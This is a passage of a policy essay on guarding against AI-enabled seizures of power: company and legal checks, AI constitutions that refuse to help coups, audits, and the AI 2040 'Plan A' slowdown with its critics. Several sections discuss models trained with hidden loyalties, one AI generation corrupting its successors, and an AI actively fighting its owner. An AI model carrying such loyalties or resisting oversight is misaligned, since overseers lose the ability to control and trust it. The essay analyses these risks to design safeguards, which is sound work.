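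Weapons could have built-in limits as well. A missile that disables itself in foreign airspace needs only location data, but one that fires only in response to an attack needs reliable evidence of who started the war, and both sides would have reasons to falsify that evidence. In either case, rivals would need to confirm that most of the arsenal had these limits. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures this drastic today.

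Changes to American law are more realistic. Presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking Congress first, reporting them within 48 hours and ending them within 60 days. One proposed reform would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike by AI systems might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so the law would need to define combat operations more broadly. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president inform only eight congressional leaders.

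A law like this wouldn't stop a president who was willing to break it, but it would make abuse more visible and more damaging to the president at home. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might reassure a rival, even if no single one would.

These proposals are for the United States, but some would suit other leaders. Giving the legislature new powers would do little to make a Chinese promise more credible, because the Communist Party controls the legislature. But holding chips abroad would bind China as effectively as it would bind the United States.

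### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

All of this is hardest if rivals are sure that the United States will gain decisive power and wants to use it against them. But they may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would attack.

Suppose a rival thinks that an early war would do it 15 units of harm and that American domination would do 100. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain decisive power, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of abuse is below 15%. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such power is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so. The chance of American dominance is then 25%, and the rival will wait as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below 60%. A promise far too weak to prevent a war in the first case could therefore be enough when American dominance is less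 certain.

The promise may also only have to last for a limited time. If rivals expect to catch up in five years, it needs to protect them until then.

An early promise of restraint is much more useful than a late one. As the leader's AI improves, rivals will doubt its power less, so they will need stronger reassurance just when the leader has less reason to offer it.

### Checks inside the leading institution

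Reassuring foreign governments does little to protect the leader's own citizens. For them, Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes safeguards against loyal AI workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to powerful AI.

AI companies would forbid their systems to help with a coup, and several independent teams would try to make the systems break this rule. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. The companies would also tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent groups access to their best systems.

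Forethought wants security that protects AI from a company's own senior executives. Companies normally protect their AI from thieves and foreign spies, but a chief executive, unlike them, has the right to give staff orders. A company might therefore require separate teams to approve any change to a model's training, with no one person in charge of them all.

Governments would write these measures into contracts and laws. The legislature, as well as the executive, would need technical experts, so that a president's staff would not be the only people able to understand the systems. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup.

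This last limit might have to be very strict. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Splitting an AI army among ten commanders therefore helps little if a tenth of it can capture the government.

| Check | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rules about what the AI may do | The company's leaders, by retraining it |
| Voluntary audits and outside access | The company's leaders |
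| Security against executives | Executives and security staff acting together |
| Terms in a government contract | The company and the government, if they agree |
| Several suppliers of military AI | The head of government, unless the law requires them |
| Audits and oversight required by law | The legislature, or an executive that ignores the law |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these checks on the way to seizing power, but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially. Some checks take more than one person to remove, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think seriously about a coup.

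The contract terms are strongest when the company and the government distrust each other. If a president and a chief executive plan a power grab together, the two parties who could enforce the contract are the ones breaking it. Legal duties to courts, the legislature and outside auditors are more useful in that case.

Leaders also have a reason to accept strong checks early, while none of them knows who will end up with the most powerful AI. A president who may lose the next election and a company that may fall behind both benefit from limits on the eventual winner. Once it is clear who the winner will be, that winner has much less to gain from the limits.

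### What AI systems refuse to do

If AI replaces the people who might refuse a tyrant's orders, companies can train it to refuse them too.

In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation a power grab once required.

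OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build products with its models, then those of ordinary users. The 2025 versions also rule out some uses, including mass surveillance. The ranking can stop a customer from overriding a safety rule, but it offers less protection if the people who write OpenAI's rules are untrustworthy.

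Anthropic's promise has a similar weakness, because the company can rewrite the constitution. The document also covers only the models that Anthropic makes generally available. A company could train another version for a government or for its own researchers, and the public might never know how that version differed.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that published rules could "go out of the window very quickly" in a constitutional crisis. A government might secretly order a company to change them, or the company might have trained its AI to ignore them from the start. Patell and Guest add that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

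These rules are still worth having because a plotter who has to retrain the AI first needs time and probably help, and an employee may object or an auditor may notice. Forethought would extend the rules to AI systems that do AI research, so that they refuse to give their successors hidden loyalties. Otherwise a chief executive could corrupt one generation of AI and let it corrupt all the later ones.

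An AI that judges whether its owner's orders are legitimate could judge wrongly. If it only refuses, people can still do the job themselves or ask a court. The mistake would be much more dangerous if the AI actively fought its owner, so it is safer to train AI only to refuse.

### Outside audits

An AI's refusals are convincing only if outsiders can check how the company trained it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would be "very happy" with independent auditors who could verify a company's answers, but he thinks publishing the research would be better. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that the public would have to trust the auditors to be honest and competent. The auditors would also have limited information and could not discuss it with experts elsewhere.

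Having several auditors helps if they work independently. If each has a 40% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one of three will find it is 78%. If all three study the same records, which the company chooses, that chance could be close to 40%.

It also matters who receives the audit results. If only the executive branch sees them, they could help it restrain the company, but nobody else would know whether the president had secretly ordered the AI to be loyal to the presidency. Auditors who also report to courts, legislators and the public protect against abuse by either the company or the president.

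### AI 2040: Plan A

While the measures described so far try to restrain an actor that is far ahead, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* looks for ways to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead. Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published it in July 2026. It is a fictional history of the years to 2040 that recommends a course for governments, called Plan A.

The team doesn't expect the winner of an AI race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. They also think that if alignment succeeds, a tiny group, or one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of that group's options would amount to taking over the world. The team suspects that the heads of the leading companies understand this and go ahead because they each trust themselves more than their rivals.

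In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. Each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the other is doing. The two countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They then use that AI to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives around 2040, but the two countries could wait longer if the alignment work were not finished.

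Verification would start with the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments could control new supplies. They would find existing chips from sales records and the high power use of large data centres. The Plan A team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to data centres that both countries could inspect. According to 80,000 Hours, the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

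**Research transparency** would go much further than current practice. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". The plan separates the data centres that serve customers from those that develop new AI. Almost all the research would become public, but customers' conversations would not. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models. Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would help protect the weights, because copying a 10-terabyte model would then take nearly four months.

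This would make the leader's character less important in two ways. A company could not easily hide a loyalty in its AI, because there would be a public record of each step in the training. It would also struggle to keep a lead, because competitors could copy its methods. In the scenario, dozens of companies in several countries are near the frontier.

Transparency would restrain governments too. If a regulator punished a company, outsiders could judge from the evidence whether the company had been dangerous or merely unpopular with the president.

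**Reversibility** is meant to keep either country from gaining if the deal collapses. Each would hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres, or each would build its new centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Kokotajlo does not claim that any of this would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. Even with many companies, "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" might share power among themselves. The plan therefore adds other protections, such as payments to all citizens from AI profits and honest AI advisers that could help voters notice when they were losing power.

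The team members estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo cites a risk of about 15% that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if adopted, but he considers every alternative worse.

### What critics say about Plan A

The scenario assumes a good American government. Astral Codex Ten notes that America makes only wise choices in it, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario just assumes the government will do what the team recommends. Plan A therefore still relies on the government that negotiates the deal, though not on the character of whoever would have won the race.

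A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post asks why a government that thought AI companies were too powerful would not take them over. The government would have legal tools to do so, and voters might support it. The result could be a single national project with the concentrated power that Plan A is supposed to prevent.

Another criticism is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators consider this dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid bargaining like this, and that they would hardly let a rival cripple their economy without first knowing how they would settle disputes.

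Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but still thought the loose version was a big improvement on the present. Séb Krier, another critic, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects this as a misrepresentation.

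The off switches also depend on who controls them. China might disable everyone's AI if its own economy needed AI less than America's did, or an unstable president might do it for reasons unrelated to safety. As with MAIM, there would be no clear sign that a rival had begun a dangerous AI project. The switches make each leader less able to dominate the other, but both countries have to trust that neither leader will use them recklessly.

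A deal may be hard to reach at all. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to China like containment. Kokotajlo expects whichever country is behind to want a deal more. If so, the best time to negotiate may be when neither country is sure it will win.

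The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about what would happen if a deal to hold back better AI software broke down. The world would have kept building computing power in the meantime, with the total growing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI progress, about five times faster. A 100-fold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

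The team answers that both sides would destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. That would work only if the destruction was quick and nearly complete. If one country kept 10% of a 10,000-fold increase, it would still have 1,000 times as much computing power as before the deal. A breakdown could then give a reckless or power-seeking leader a larger advantage than the original race would have.

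Governments might keep the power for themselves under Plan A, which gives them physical access to nearly all use of AI. According to the critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's caps would let only about a millionth of the world's AI computing power run with a firm guarantee that nobody kept a record. A reader commenting on that essay adds that the governments carrying out the plan could always choose a version that gave them more power, for example by dropping the privacy rules.

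Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse without a deal, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. Power shared by several governments, some of them democratic, is also less dangerous than power held by one global dictator. These are good reasons to prefer Plan A to a race, but the plan would still need enforceable rules about what governments could look at to protect privacy.

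### Is it stable to spread dangerous AI?

The earlier objection to having several projects, that any one of them could cause a disaster, is most serious for a plan with dozens of developers. Suppose 24 companies each have a 1% chance per year of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does so is about 91%, compared with about 10% for a single company. To keep the ten-year risk near 2%, each company would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

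The problem could also grow with time. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI that now needs a data centre the size of a small city may one day need only a university's computers. Anyone could hide that much equipment, so countries could no longer verify a deal. Publishing research might bring that day closer. The team's rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites.

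A commenter in an *AI 2040* discussion proposes the opposite of Plan A, which is to let only carefully vetted people know how to build advanced AI and make sharing that knowledge a serious crime. This might slow progress a great deal, but the vetters would decide who could build AI, so their character would matter enormously.

Supporters of Plan A reply that the plan would spread research and access to AI without letting people use AI however they want. Companies would run the models on monitored computers, where the AI would refuse dangerous requests and keep records of high-risk work. The plan also bans new advanced models that anyone can download.

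This ban matters a lot for biological weapons. In the discussion below *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one reader predicted that without the ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. Someone from the scenario's team agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. Kokotajlo considers misuse by small groups mostly manageable, except with biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

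Supporters also expect secret projects to be slow. A reply to Mowshowitz's collection of reactions estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Astral Codex Ten reports that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That delay would protect a ten-year plan but not a 50-year one.

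Concentrating control of AI also has risks. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with those companies, rather than openness regardless of the risks.

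The replies work best while the shared limits hold. The 91% figure is based on the assumptions that the companies fail independently and that nobody can contain a failure. Common rules, inspections and good defences would lower each company's risk and could keep an accident small. But if the limits collapsed, Plan A would leave more actors able to cause a catastrophe than a plan with a single leader.

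The best compromise between wide access and strict control depends on the capability. Wide access to AI that helps with law, medicine or software makes it harder for one group to dominate, and most of the harm from misuse is repairable. Designing a pandemic is different, because one success could kill millions. It makes sense to spread general capability widely and strictly control the few uses where a single attacker could do irreparable harm.

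### Which safeguards work against which leaders

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the leader has not yet gained decisive power.

| Safeguard | Reckless company | Authoritarian state | Ideological faction | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise of restraint | Weak | Weak | Very weak | The leader breaks it when nobody can punish it |
| Chips held abroad | Little use | Moderate | Weak | The leader seizes them or values dominance more |
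| AI that refuses to help with a power grab | Little use | Weak, because the state can write the rules | Moderate | Whoever controls the training removes the refusal |
| Independent audits | Strong | Weak without foreign inspectors | Moderate | Auditors are corrupt, or the AI's faults are too well hidden |
| Several military suppliers and commanders | Little use | Weak | Strong | The commanders cooperate, or one of them has enough force |
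| Oversight by courts and legislators | Strong | Very weak | Moderate | The executive ignores them, or the faction controls them |
| Published research | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Secret projects copy it, or people see abuse but can't stop it |
| Many developers near the frontier | Weak, and may increase accidents | Strong abroad, weak at home | Strong | One developer causes a disaster, or several share power |
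| Verified slowdown with off switches | Strong | Strong abroad, weak at home | Moderate | The deal collapses and stored computing power speeds up the race |
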